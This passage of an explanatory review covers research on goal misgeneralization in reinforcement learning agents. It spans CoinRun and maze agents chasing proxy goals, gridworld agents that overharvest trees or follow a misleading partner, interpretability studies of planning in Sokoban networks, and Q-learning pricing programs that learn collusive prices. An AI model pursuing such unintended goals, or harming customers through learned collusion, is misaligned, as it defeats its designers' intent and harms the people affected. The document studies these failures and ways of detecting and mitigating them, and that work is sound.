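| Goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path mostly random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path leads to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classifies the misdirected path as goal-directed, but not the random one. However, the researchers scripted all four kinds of path, designing the second to imitate what the maze agents had done, and did not run the test on the trained game-playing networks. The experiment shows that the definition can separate the two failures in a simple case. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

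The label "agent" also doesn't imply planning. The devices in this comparison reacted only to the square in front of them. Barnett's lander forecasts nothing, but it would probably count as an agent if compared only with devices this simple. The test measures only whether a goal is a good description of behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

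*Goal Misgeneralization* also defines the term by behaviour. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without further tuning. A model is capable of a task if it needs little tuning to perform the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting but behaves consistently with some other goal. Under this definition, the model need not represent that goal internally or desire to pursue it.

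This definition is stricter than Langosco and colleagues' in one respect. Suppose a CoinRun agent could run to the end of a level but could not stop at a coin in the middle, even after some tuning. Langosco and colleagues would still count this as goal misgeneralization, since the agent acts purposefully and scores badly, but Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure.

### An agent that outlived its monsters

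In most of these experiments, researchers changed the game between training and testing. In Monster Gridworld, another example from *Goal Misgeneralization*, the only change is that the game lasts longer in testing.

The grid starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gets +1 for collecting an apple and -1 for colliding with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, the collision instead destroys both the monster and the shield, with no penalty. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

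One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. When the researchers ran these agents for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields that were no longer useful. They gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. The failure was partial, because they still shifted somewhat towards apples.

By destroying the monsters, the agents created conditions that they had not trained for and handled badly. Less skilled agents that failed to destroy the monsters would have stayed in the situation they had trained for.

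Training also included evidence against the mistake. The agents earned reward for the apples they ate and never earned any for picking up a shield. But an agent that always preferred shields would have lost very little reward in the first 25 steps, so training did little to correct that preference. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did see the grid without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

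### How much variety is enough?

The longer episodes worked because they included situations in which the proxy and the goal required different actions. Other kinds of variety don't help. The CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every one. The agents learned to handle almost any arrangement of obstacles, which made them better at reaching the right-hand end even when the coin was somewhere else.

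A small amount of the right variety in training can greatly reduce goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues found far less of it in CoinRun when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

The problem was harder to fix in the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agents improved, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

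Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied this more systematically in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), again with feed-forward networks and PPO. They varied the share of training levels that separate the goal from the proxy, from 0.001% to 10%. In two of their three grid-worlds, one with cheese usually in a corner and one with keys and chests, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels kept producing misgeneralization until that share reached about 10%. In the third, where cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked well in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

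They also give a mathematical reason why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the total reward for each level lies between 0 and 1, and the goal and the proxy differ in a share α of training levels. A policy that follows the proxy in those levels and is perfect in the rest loses at most α on average. Real training stops within some distance ε of the best possible score, so this policy is good enough if α is no greater than ε. For instance, if the cheese were outside the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always went to the corner would still score at least 0.99 on average, but it could score zero if the cheese were always elsewhere.

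Their remedy is to train against regret, which is the difference between the best possible score in a level and the score the policy achieves there:

regret(π, level) = best achievable score − score of π

An adversary looks for levels in which the policy's regret is high, and the policy trains on those. In the maze example the corner-seeking mouse has no regret in 99% of levels, but its regret may be as high as 1 in the rest, so the adversary would concentrate on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the worst regret the adversary can find is within ε of the minimum, the policy will also be within ε of the best possible score in any mixture of the available levels. (The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in. One policy could then be perfect in every level, so the minimum is zero.)

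Their experiments only partly support this. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of levels, every regret-based method they tried learned the intended goal, while ordinary training did not. The best method, which could edit levels and calculated regret exactly, still learned the intended goal in all three environments when only one level in 100,000 distinguished that goal from the proxy.

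In practice, though, the best achievable score is usually unknown. As a realistic substitute, the researchers used the highest score the agent had ever obtained in a level. With this substitute, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests, where an agent rarely gets a high score by chance in a level with few chests.

Using variety as a remedy also requires designers to know or discover what to vary. The adversary can only choose from levels that the simulator can produce, and the reward has to be right in the rare levels it finds. If every available level is like Hubinger's training mazes, the adversary can't find one that reveals the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two goals have the same best policies throughout training but call for very different behaviour elsewhere, a training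 method that could produce any fully capable agent could produce one that pursues the wrong goal. Real methods have inductive biases, however, and may happen to favour the intended goal.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a way around this problem in CoinRun. Their agent explored 50 of the changed levels without reward, and a proprietary algorithm used the images to construct two guesses about what the original reward had been for. One guess matched reaching the coin and the other matched reaching the right-hand end. A person could then indicate the correct one by choosing between two pictures. After further training on that guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the original agent. An agent that pursued both guesses, without the human choice, got it in 65.42%. However, the method needs access to the changed environment before the agent has to perform there.

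### Goals that outlast their training

The experiments so far show that a learner can acquire an unintended goal, but they do little to help predict which one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on many combinations of goals to look for patterns that would help.

Their agents, also trained with PPO, navigate small mazes on an 8 by 8 grid. Each maze contains an object such as a red cross. Reaching it gives a reward of +1, and every other step gives −0.1. The training objects come in three colours and four shapes, for 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy on each of the eight red or black objects as a second goal. They left out blue second goals because the network handles blue and red symmetrically. That gave 12 agents with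 one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. Further agents, trained with an irrelevant second object in some mazes, brought the total to 298.

For the tests, they added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. For each pair, they put each agent in mazes containing both objects 100 times and recorded which one it reached first, if either.

An agent trained to find a single object has no obvious reason to choose consistently between two unfamiliar ones. To test whether these agents did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as in the Elo system that ranks chess players. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the agent's choices and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This figure measures how consistent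 an agent's preferences are, not how accurately Brown and Young could predict them from the agent's training.

"Risks from Learned Optimization", the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, predicted that systems that search for ways to meet an objective would behave coherently. These results suggest caution about inferring such a search from coherent behaviour. A policy that moved towards whichever object had the more attractive colour and shape would also rank objects consistently, without forecasting anything. Brown and Young did not look inside their networks, so it is unknown whether their agents worked this way.

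Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent also followed colour when it chose the yellow gem. A rule such as "networks prefer shape" therefore can't reliably predict what a particular agent will pursue.

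Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. One trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Across the agents trained in two stages, features that appeared only in the first goal remained much more attractive than they would have been without the first stage.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and left its preference for the new one weak. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

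### A small model of how preferences form

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It ignores the network's 4.8 million weights and follows just ten hidden variables, as many as there are colours and shapes. Those variables determine how much the agent values each feature. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Faced with objects a and b, the agent reaches a first with probability

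e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The model then simulates training. With only the goal object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability p = e^v / (1 + e^v). Simulated training adjusts the values so as to increase

J = p + τ h(p), with h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Here τ is a constant (no longer a path), and h is the entropy, which is greatest when the outcome is most uncertain. The entropy term keeps the model from predicting that agents become perfect. The slope of J with respect to p is 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p), or 1 − τv, so training raises the value of the goal object until v reaches 1/τ.

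A simplified example shows why early goals persist. All features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn. Because τ is 0.5, training stops when the goal object's value reaches 2. The agent trains on a red cross and then on a red diamond.

| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on the red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After further training on the red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

At the start of the second stage, the red diamond already has a value of 1 because it is red. It needs only 1 more to reach 2, and red and diamond share that increase equally. Red rises to 1.5 and diamond to 0.5, although diamond would have reached 1 if the agent had trained on the red diamond alone. Crosses keep their value of 1 because the second-stage mazes contain no crosses. The red cross is now worth 2.5 and the red diamond 2, so in a maze with both, this imaginary agent would more often go for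 its old goal than for the one it has just trained on.

The full model adds a matrix that makes some features easier to learn than others and allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 parameters once for all 298 agents. Given only an agent's training history, the fitted model correctly predicts the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut cases when it must also account for episodes in which the agent reaches neither object, and in 79.03% when those episodes are excluded.

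These percentages come from agents that the researchers also used to fit the model, but it did almost as well on agents they held back. They measured its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when predicted and observed frequencies match. On held-back agents the average error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for a model that assigns every outcome the same probability. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.207, so the earlier stage matters too. The order of the stages matters less overall, since a version without order information had an error of 0.155. A model fitted only to single-stage agents also predicted the two-stage agents much better than guessing did.

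The model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner theory of how animals learn associations, in which a familiar cue can block learning about a new one that appears alongside it. It doesn't require an agent to foresee consequences, but it is compatible with foresight, because a planner could use the same values to decide which object to plan a route to.

Brown and Young used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with one training run per agent. They studied training in stages because developers of frontier AI systems also train in stages, but two stages in a maze are a very simple version of that process.

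### Were these agents built to fail?

Most of these examples come from researchers who were looking for failures. In Langosco and colleagues' first two games, the proxy and the goal always coincided in training, so the agent had no way of knowing which one its designers meant. The tests then separated the two completely. Shah and his co-authors admit in *Goal Misgeneralization* that they designed many of their examples to fail, and that such examples are therefore little evidence of how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice.

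The objection is right about frequency, because a designed failure can't show how often an ordinary project will go wrong. But it still refutes the claim that correct rewards and thorough training are enough to give a competent agent the right goal.

Langosco and colleagues reply that both of their conditions are easily met, because almost every real problem calls for varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Opportunities for failure are therefore common. But meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee failure, so it doesn't follow that failure is common.

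Some cases arose without anyone arranging them. *Goal Misgeneralization* includes an agent from another project that learned to follow a partner and kept doing so when the partner led it astray. It also lists image classifiers from earlier work. One was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and another based its pneumonia diagnoses partly on which hospital had taken the X-ray. The classifiers show that real data contain misleading proxies and that networks learn them, but they are weaker evidence of competent pursuit because a classifier only outputs a label and doesn't have to steer around obstacles to reach a goal.

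The more recent experiments are less selective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report how the failure grows or disappears as the training mixture changes, including when ordinary training succeeds. Brown and Young tested every pair of objects, not just the alarming ones. But neither study provides a failure rate for practical systems. Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose the proxies themselves, and Brown and Young's agents often faced two objects with no correct choice between them.

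Shah and his co-authors suggested a more direct measurement. Researchers could list features that never changed during a system's training, vary each of them in tests, and count how many changes lead to goal misgeneralization.

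## Were those agents really not planning?

Barnett's lander could not plan, because he gave it three rules and nothing else. The game-playing agents are harder to judge, because model-free training can produce agents that plan. An agent that runs past the coin may only be reacting to what is on the screen, or it may be planning a route to the end of the level. If it plans, it still shows that a correct reward can produce the wrong goal, but it is not an example of a hazard without planning.

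### The critic and the permeable wall

The most direct evidence about CoinRun comes from the agent's critic, which shares layers with the actor that chooses its moves. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference.

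They then altered the wall at the end of the level so the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate peaked just to the left of this wall, where the coin had always been in training. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

The agent kept going once it was on the far side of the wall, even though the critic's estimates were lower there. An agent planning in the simplest way would forecast where each move would take it and choose the move with the highest estimate from the critic. It might still have walked into the wall, since every end wall in training was solid and its forecasts could have been out of date, but once on the far side it should have turned back or at least stayed close.

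Actor and critic could differ like this because "keep moving right" and "get to the wall" always earned the same reward in training.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence against planning towards the critic's estimate, but not against other kinds of planning. The agent would have gone through the wall if it had been planning to get as far right as possible, or if it had been looking ahead only far enough to check that a jump would clear a buzzsaw and otherwise moving right out of habit.

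Since the network has no memory, it would have to build any plan from scratch in a single pass, but the Leela chess network shows that some look-ahead is possible that way.

### Does more time to think help?

Researchers have studied planning by model-free agents most closely in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small warehouse. Foresight is valuable because the player cannot pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

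In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network with memory to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Before each move, the network processes the image of the game several times, in rounds called ticks, and it carries its internal state over to the next move. Although no part of the network was designed to simulate the game, it solved 99% of unseen levels, compared with 84% for a network designed to run forward simulations. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

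Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to generalize across many different situations, learn from little data and benefit from extra time to think. The last is the most informative, because a very good set of heuristics could also generalize well. To test it, they made the agent do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level, so it could process the same picture for longer. Its performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%, while a simpler network with memory did not improve.

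A stored response is ready at once, so extra time should not improve it. If extra time does improve a network's play, the network might be comparing futures, or it might only be finishing taking in the board. Guez and colleagues asked whether a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly should itself count as planning. If planning means comparing represented consequences, their tests aren't enough to answer that question, and someone has to look inside the network.

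### Reading a plan and rewriting it

Bush and colleagues did this with a network of the same design, using probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, their probes read the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never".

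These are facts about the future, so nobody can check them until the level is over. The simplest probes each took as input only the 32 numbers that the network stored for one square. A powerful probe might have computed the agent's route itself, so Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the raw picture of the board. Those probes did far worse, which suggests that the network had already computed the route.

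The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network first represented a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent was forced to wait for five steps, the plan decoded by the probes became steadily more accurate.

Reading a plan does not establish that the agent uses it. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They then edited the network's activity at chosen squares:

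new activity = old activity + w,

where w is the pattern that the probe associates with a particular answer. They added the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the whole level by the long route.

| What they edited | Success with the probe's pattern | Success with a random pattern |
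|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The agent completed the new route, so the edit did more than make it swerve at one square. Bush and colleagues also saved copies of the network during training and found that it began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could read its plans well.

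These levels were simple and made by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Editing a box's planned direction changed its movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. Edits to the agent's own planned route rarely worked.

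Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box somewhere it could not easily leave. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the edits failed because they had edited only one square while the rest of the network still held contradictory information, rather than because the network was rejecting bad plans.

The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. The agent's plans were worse than usual when a circle began, and improved faster than usual while it lasted. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. So the circles mostly seem to give the network time to work on its plan. The circling itself could easily be a habit, because training would reward an agent that walked harmlessly whenever its plan was unfinished.

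### Holding a plan and choosing between plans

A network could represent its whole future route without having considered any other. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore distinguished a plan, a sequence of future actions, from search, which generates several plans, evaluates them and selects the best. In 2024 they found strong evidence of plans and very little evidence of search. They could not find a number in the network representing how good each plan was, and the benefit of waiting did not depend on how much work a standard search algorithm needed to solve the level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not explicitly search.

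Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that they could read its plan without probes. The network's activity is divided into channels, each a grid with one number per square. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will go in a particular direction, such as right.

The researchers could then read from the network's weights how it builds a path:

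1. Activity starts next to the boxes and the targets.
2. At each tick, the weights extend a path to the square where a push in that direction would take the box, or trace it back from a target in the same way.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a path that runs into them and erase it, which lets another path develop.
4. If two paths leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

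The second step contains part of a model of the environment, since it encodes how a push moves a box. To check the fourth step, the researchers built a level with two equally good paths. When they deleted the connections through which the paths suppress each other, both paths stayed active.

They also erased what channels carried over from one step to the next. Doing this to 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they repeated the test with 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the reduction was still 41.3%.

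This network clearly plans. It represents where its pushes would take the boxes, and its choice depends on competition between the resulting paths. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call it a mesa-optimizer, the first known example that acts in an environment. That is more debatable, because the 2019 definition requires an explicitly represented objective. They argue that the activity in the path channels works much like an estimate of value, but it doesn't account for a path's length, even though each step reduces the reward. The network generally chooses short paths only because they connect to a target sooner.

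They studied one network in detail and found the same main mechanisms in four others that they trained separately.

### How far does Sokoban generalize?

These results may still be relevant to CoinRun, although the Sokoban network has features that make planning easier to learn. It has a memory, goes over each picture several times and keeps its activity in a grid that matches the board.

However, plans also turn up in Sokoban networks without memory. Bush and colleagues trained a plain feed-forward network with 24 blocks of layers and used the same probes on each block. Planned box movements became easier to read up to about the tenth block, and the agent's own planned movements up to about the sixteenth, as if the network first planned where the boxes should go and then how the agent would get behind them. Editing these plans changed what the agent did. Bush and colleagues call the evidence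 preliminary, but in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues also found a readable plan that a feed-forward network had formed in a single pass.

Langosco and colleagues' agents used feed-forward networks of the same general kind, so their lack of memory doesn't prove that they don't plan. A better reason to doubt that they plan is that CoinRun requires less foresight than Sokoban. A player can get through most of a CoinRun level by going right and reacting to each obstacle in turn, but playing Sokoban one move at a time would soon jam a box into a corner.

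Planning may also take a different form in another game. Bush and colleagues trained a network with memory on a small version of Pac-Man and found little sign that it represented its route for the rest of the game. They had more success with a probe that covered only the next 16 steps. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they might have concluded that the agent didn't plan.

### Inside a network that misgeneralized

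In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) directly examined the network of one of the misgeneralizing agents. Langosco and colleagues had trained this agent in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese.

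Mini and colleagues tried to predict whether the agent would go to the corner or the cheese, using about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two split at some square. Using three distances, they predicted correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. This looks more like a learned attraction to nearby cheese than planning, because straight-line distance doesn't affect the length of the journey.

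They then found that, about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels became active at the cheese's location. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the splitting point changed 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but only 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

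The network has 32,768 numbers at that depth, and setting just one of them, in one of these channels, to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. The agent was much harder to steer to some locations, especially those far from its usual path to the corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

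The edits resemble those in Sokoban, but the channels represent where the cheese is now, not where the agent will be after its next moves. A heat-seeking missile also has an internal signal for its target's position, and altering that signal would redirect the missile even though it does no planning.

Langosco and colleagues' mazes have only one route between any two squares, so the correct turn at a junction can depend on walls a long way off. Random mazes were also Vendrov's example of a task that favours search. The agent's network may trace a route back from its destination, as the Sokoban networks do, which would be planning. Or it may rely on cruder cues, such as the general direction of the corner, though these should often fail in a large maze.

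If the maze agent does trace a route, it is a small version of Barnett's route-finder. It plans its path correctly, but to the wrong destination, set by a learned attraction. A later post, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, describes a possible mechanism for choosing among several targets. Strong negative activity marks regions of interest and becomes much more positive as the agent collects things. This could select the next target without comparing where each choice would lead.

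### Three tests

Together these studies suggest three ways to find out whether an agent plans.

**One test is to change what an action leads to while the scene looks the same.** The experiment with the rats and the lever did this, and the permeable wall is a version of it. But a network with fixed weights and no memory always responds to the same image in the same way, whether it plans or not, so it needs some way to detect the change. One solution is to leave the agent's immediate surroundings alone and alter something further away. In a maze, for example, an experimenter could block the left-hand route 20 squares beyond a junction and open one on the right. An agent that looks that far ahead should change its turn at the junction, while one that relies on nearby cues will walk into the dead end. Passing is weaker evidence for planning than failing is against it, because long training might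 teach an agent to react to distant walls without forecasting anything.

Researchers can test for planning by finding a representation of future states inside the agent and altering it. The representation must contain more information about the future than a simple probe could extract from the image alone, and the agent must act on the altered version. To establish planning in the full sense, researchers must also find representations of alternative futures and show that the agent's choice depends on comparing them, as the 2025 Sokoban study did. A failed search is only weak evidence against planning, since the researchers may have looked for the wrong thing.

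Researchers can test for planning by varying how much computation the agent can do before it acts. If more time improves its choices, it was probably still working them out. Agents without memory cannot benefit from waiting, because they start again with each image. For those agents, researchers can check whether a plan improves from one layer to the next. Researchers could also train shallower networks on the same game and see whether long detours fail first.

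The table applies these tests to the game-playing agents. The main gap is in the first three rows, which cover the agents that pursued the wrong goal.

| Agent | Changed consequences | Altered future states | More computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Goes through the wall, so probably not planning towards the critic's estimate; other planning unknown | Unknown | Waiting can't help; change across layers unknown |
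| Cheese maze | Unknown | Unknown; the known channels track the cheese's present position | Waiting can't help; change across layers unknown |
| Keys and Chests | Unknown | Unknown | Waiting can't help; change across layers unknown |
| Sokoban, with memory | Adapts its plan in examples where walls appear or disappear | Follows the altered plan | Improves by about 5% on medium levels |
| Sokoban, without memory | Unknown | Follows the altered plan in preliminary tests | Waiting can't help; plan improves through the early layers |

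## Can a learner do lasting damage that it never foresaw?

An agent can act as if it foresaw an outcome because that outcome occurred repeatedly while it was learning. Suppose a robot can go through a door onto a one-way ramp with a pond at the bottom. Entering the pond gives a reward of −10, and everything else gives 0. The robot stores a value for each action, starting at 0. After each action, it replaces that action's value with the reward it received plus the highest stored value among the actions available where it ended up.

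On the first trip, the value of driving down the ramp falls to −10. The value of going through the door stays at 0, because the ramp's value was still 0 when the robot went through. On the second trip, the door's value falls to −10 too, and from then on the robot stays out. It has only the value −10 for going through the door, though someone watching might think it expects to get wet. The loss moves back one step per trip, so with enough trips a learner can respond to consequences many steps away without representing any of them.

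In the same way, training strengthens any behavior that tends to come before a reward, even if that behavior also causes harm that the reward doesn't measure or that shows up only later.

### Felling the last tree

Tree Gridworld, from *Goal Misgeneralization*, shows the second kind of harm. An agent moves around a grid of 10 by 10 squares that starts with ten trees, and it earns +1 for each tree it chops down. While fewer than ten trees are standing, a new one appears with probability

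r = max(r_min, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11),

where n is the number of trees left and r_min is one in a million. If this chance applies at every step, regrowth looks like this:

| Trees left | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 29% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 22% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 9% | 12 |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |

The best policy is therefore to chop less when trees are scarce. The agent learns while it acts, in 256 copies of the grid at once, and nobody ever resets them. Its history goes as follows:

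1. At first it moves at random and rarely chops anything, so the grids usually have all ten trees.
2. It learns to chop, and its reward rises. Up to this point, chopping faster has always paid.
3. It keeps chopping when only one to three trees are left. Most of the grids lose all their trees, and reward stays near zero for a long time.
4. It stops seeking out trees when only one to three are left, and the forests recover.
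5. It ends up leaving trees alone unless at least seven are standing. Most grids then have six to nine.

The agent ends up with a sensible conservation policy, which it could have learned without forecasting a collapse. But the collapse had to happen first, and the agent could learn from it only because trees eventually came back. If all 256 grids were bare, a tree would appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps. When Shah and colleagues set r_min to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and never recovered.

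The two versions of the game are identical until a grid loses its last tree, so the agent could not have learned from its earlier experience which one it was in. A planner might have done better by noticing that regrowth slows as trees disappear and extrapolating to zero, but the agent could do the damage without any foresight.

Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization by treating everything the agent has experienced so far as its training data. One could object that this is a stretch, and that the agent is just making mistakes while it learns. Either way, the agent's skill caused the damage, since the forest was safe while the agent was still moving at random.

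### Following a guide who is always wrong

*Goal Misgeneralization* takes its example of an agent that followed a misleading partner from another project. The agent had to visit five coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world full of obstacles, in an order that changed from one episode to the next. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, it sometimes had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order and might vanish partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order, although it received no reward for the following itself.

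Shah and colleagues then gave the agent an "anti-expert", a partner that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. Over 100 trials, the agent did far worse than a policy that moved at random.

This case is unusually easy to compare with incompetence. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually score 0 or 1. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a much less harmful capability failure. The misgeneralized behavior meets Barnett's standard for malign generalization, since the designers would have been better off with an agent that had broken down completely.

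The agent also received its recent reward as part of its observations, but its policy had no learned response to this evidence of its mistake. In training the partner was always right, so the agent had no practice at abandoning a partner when it was penalized. The team that built it suggested training with a wider range of partners. The penalties were only points in a game, and the failure did no permanent damage.

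### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

It is unclear whether either of these agents planned. The programs that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* more clearly did not plan, because each one chose its prices from a table of numbers.

They simulated two firms with competing products. Each firm left its pricing to its own copy of a model-free algorithm called Q-learning. In every period, both programs chose one of 15 prices at the same time, knowing only the two prices from the period before. That makes 225 possible situations and 3,375 numbers in each table. Each number, Q(s, a), estimates the future profit from charging price a in situation s. After each period the program updates one of them:

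new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the prices a′ that the program could charge next. The learning rate is α, and γ is a discount factor that makes later profits count for less. The program usually charges the price with the highest number. Sometimes it tries one at random, but less often over time.

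The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain,

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Competitive profit is what the firms earn when each charges its best price against the other in a one-off round. The profit gain is 0% under competition and 100% under perfect collusion. It was between 70% and 90% over a wide range of settings, and 85% in the setting studied most closely. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

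To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other then cut its own price, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. When both started at 1.78, for a product that cost 1 to make, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54. The program that cut first lost money overall in more than 95% of cases.

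A table can come to reflect this through the update rule. A price cut raises r immediately but leads to a situation s′ in which the rival charges less, so the best value available from there is lower. After enough trials, the table's value for the price cut includes that loss, just as the door's value came to include the pond. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that later losses hardly counted, the profit gain fell to 16%.

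The programs earned the profit their owners wanted, in the market they had trained in, so this isn't goal misgeneralization. The customers paid for that profit, and the case is relevant because a learned rule caused this harm without forecasting it.

### How realistic is the pricing result?

With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to stabilize, which is about eight years if a period lasts five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise much earlier, and that firms could train their programs in simulation before using them. However, coordination learned with one partner mostly fails with another. When the researchers re-matched trained programs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

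The simulated market was also very simple, and both firms used the same kind of algorithm. When a competitor entered and left at random, the profit gain fell below 60%. Calvano and colleagues call their conclusions tentative.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) weakens the objection about time. It attributes the slowness to Q-learning, which must estimate a separate value for every price in every situation. In the same simulated market, more advanced algorithms learned collusive prices much faster, though only in some runs.

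*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research on German petrol stations that fits the simulations. Where only two firms competed locally, margins rose once both used pricing software, but not when only one did. However, firms rarely disclose how their software works, so the research doesn't show that anything like Q-learning was responsible.

### Were the programs really punishing each other?

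Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, then froze the tables and tested them. Prices stayed high, on average two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A one-period price cut again lost money, in 92% of pairs.

But the rival reacted in much the same way to a price *rise*. When the researchers forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led to the same price or cycle of prices, so the pair would have returned there after any disturbance.

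They also tested each program against a scripted opponent that kept its price high until the program undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. About 77% of the programs undercut it within four periods and never cooperated again. If the programs had learned to account for an opponent's retaliation, this test should have shown it.

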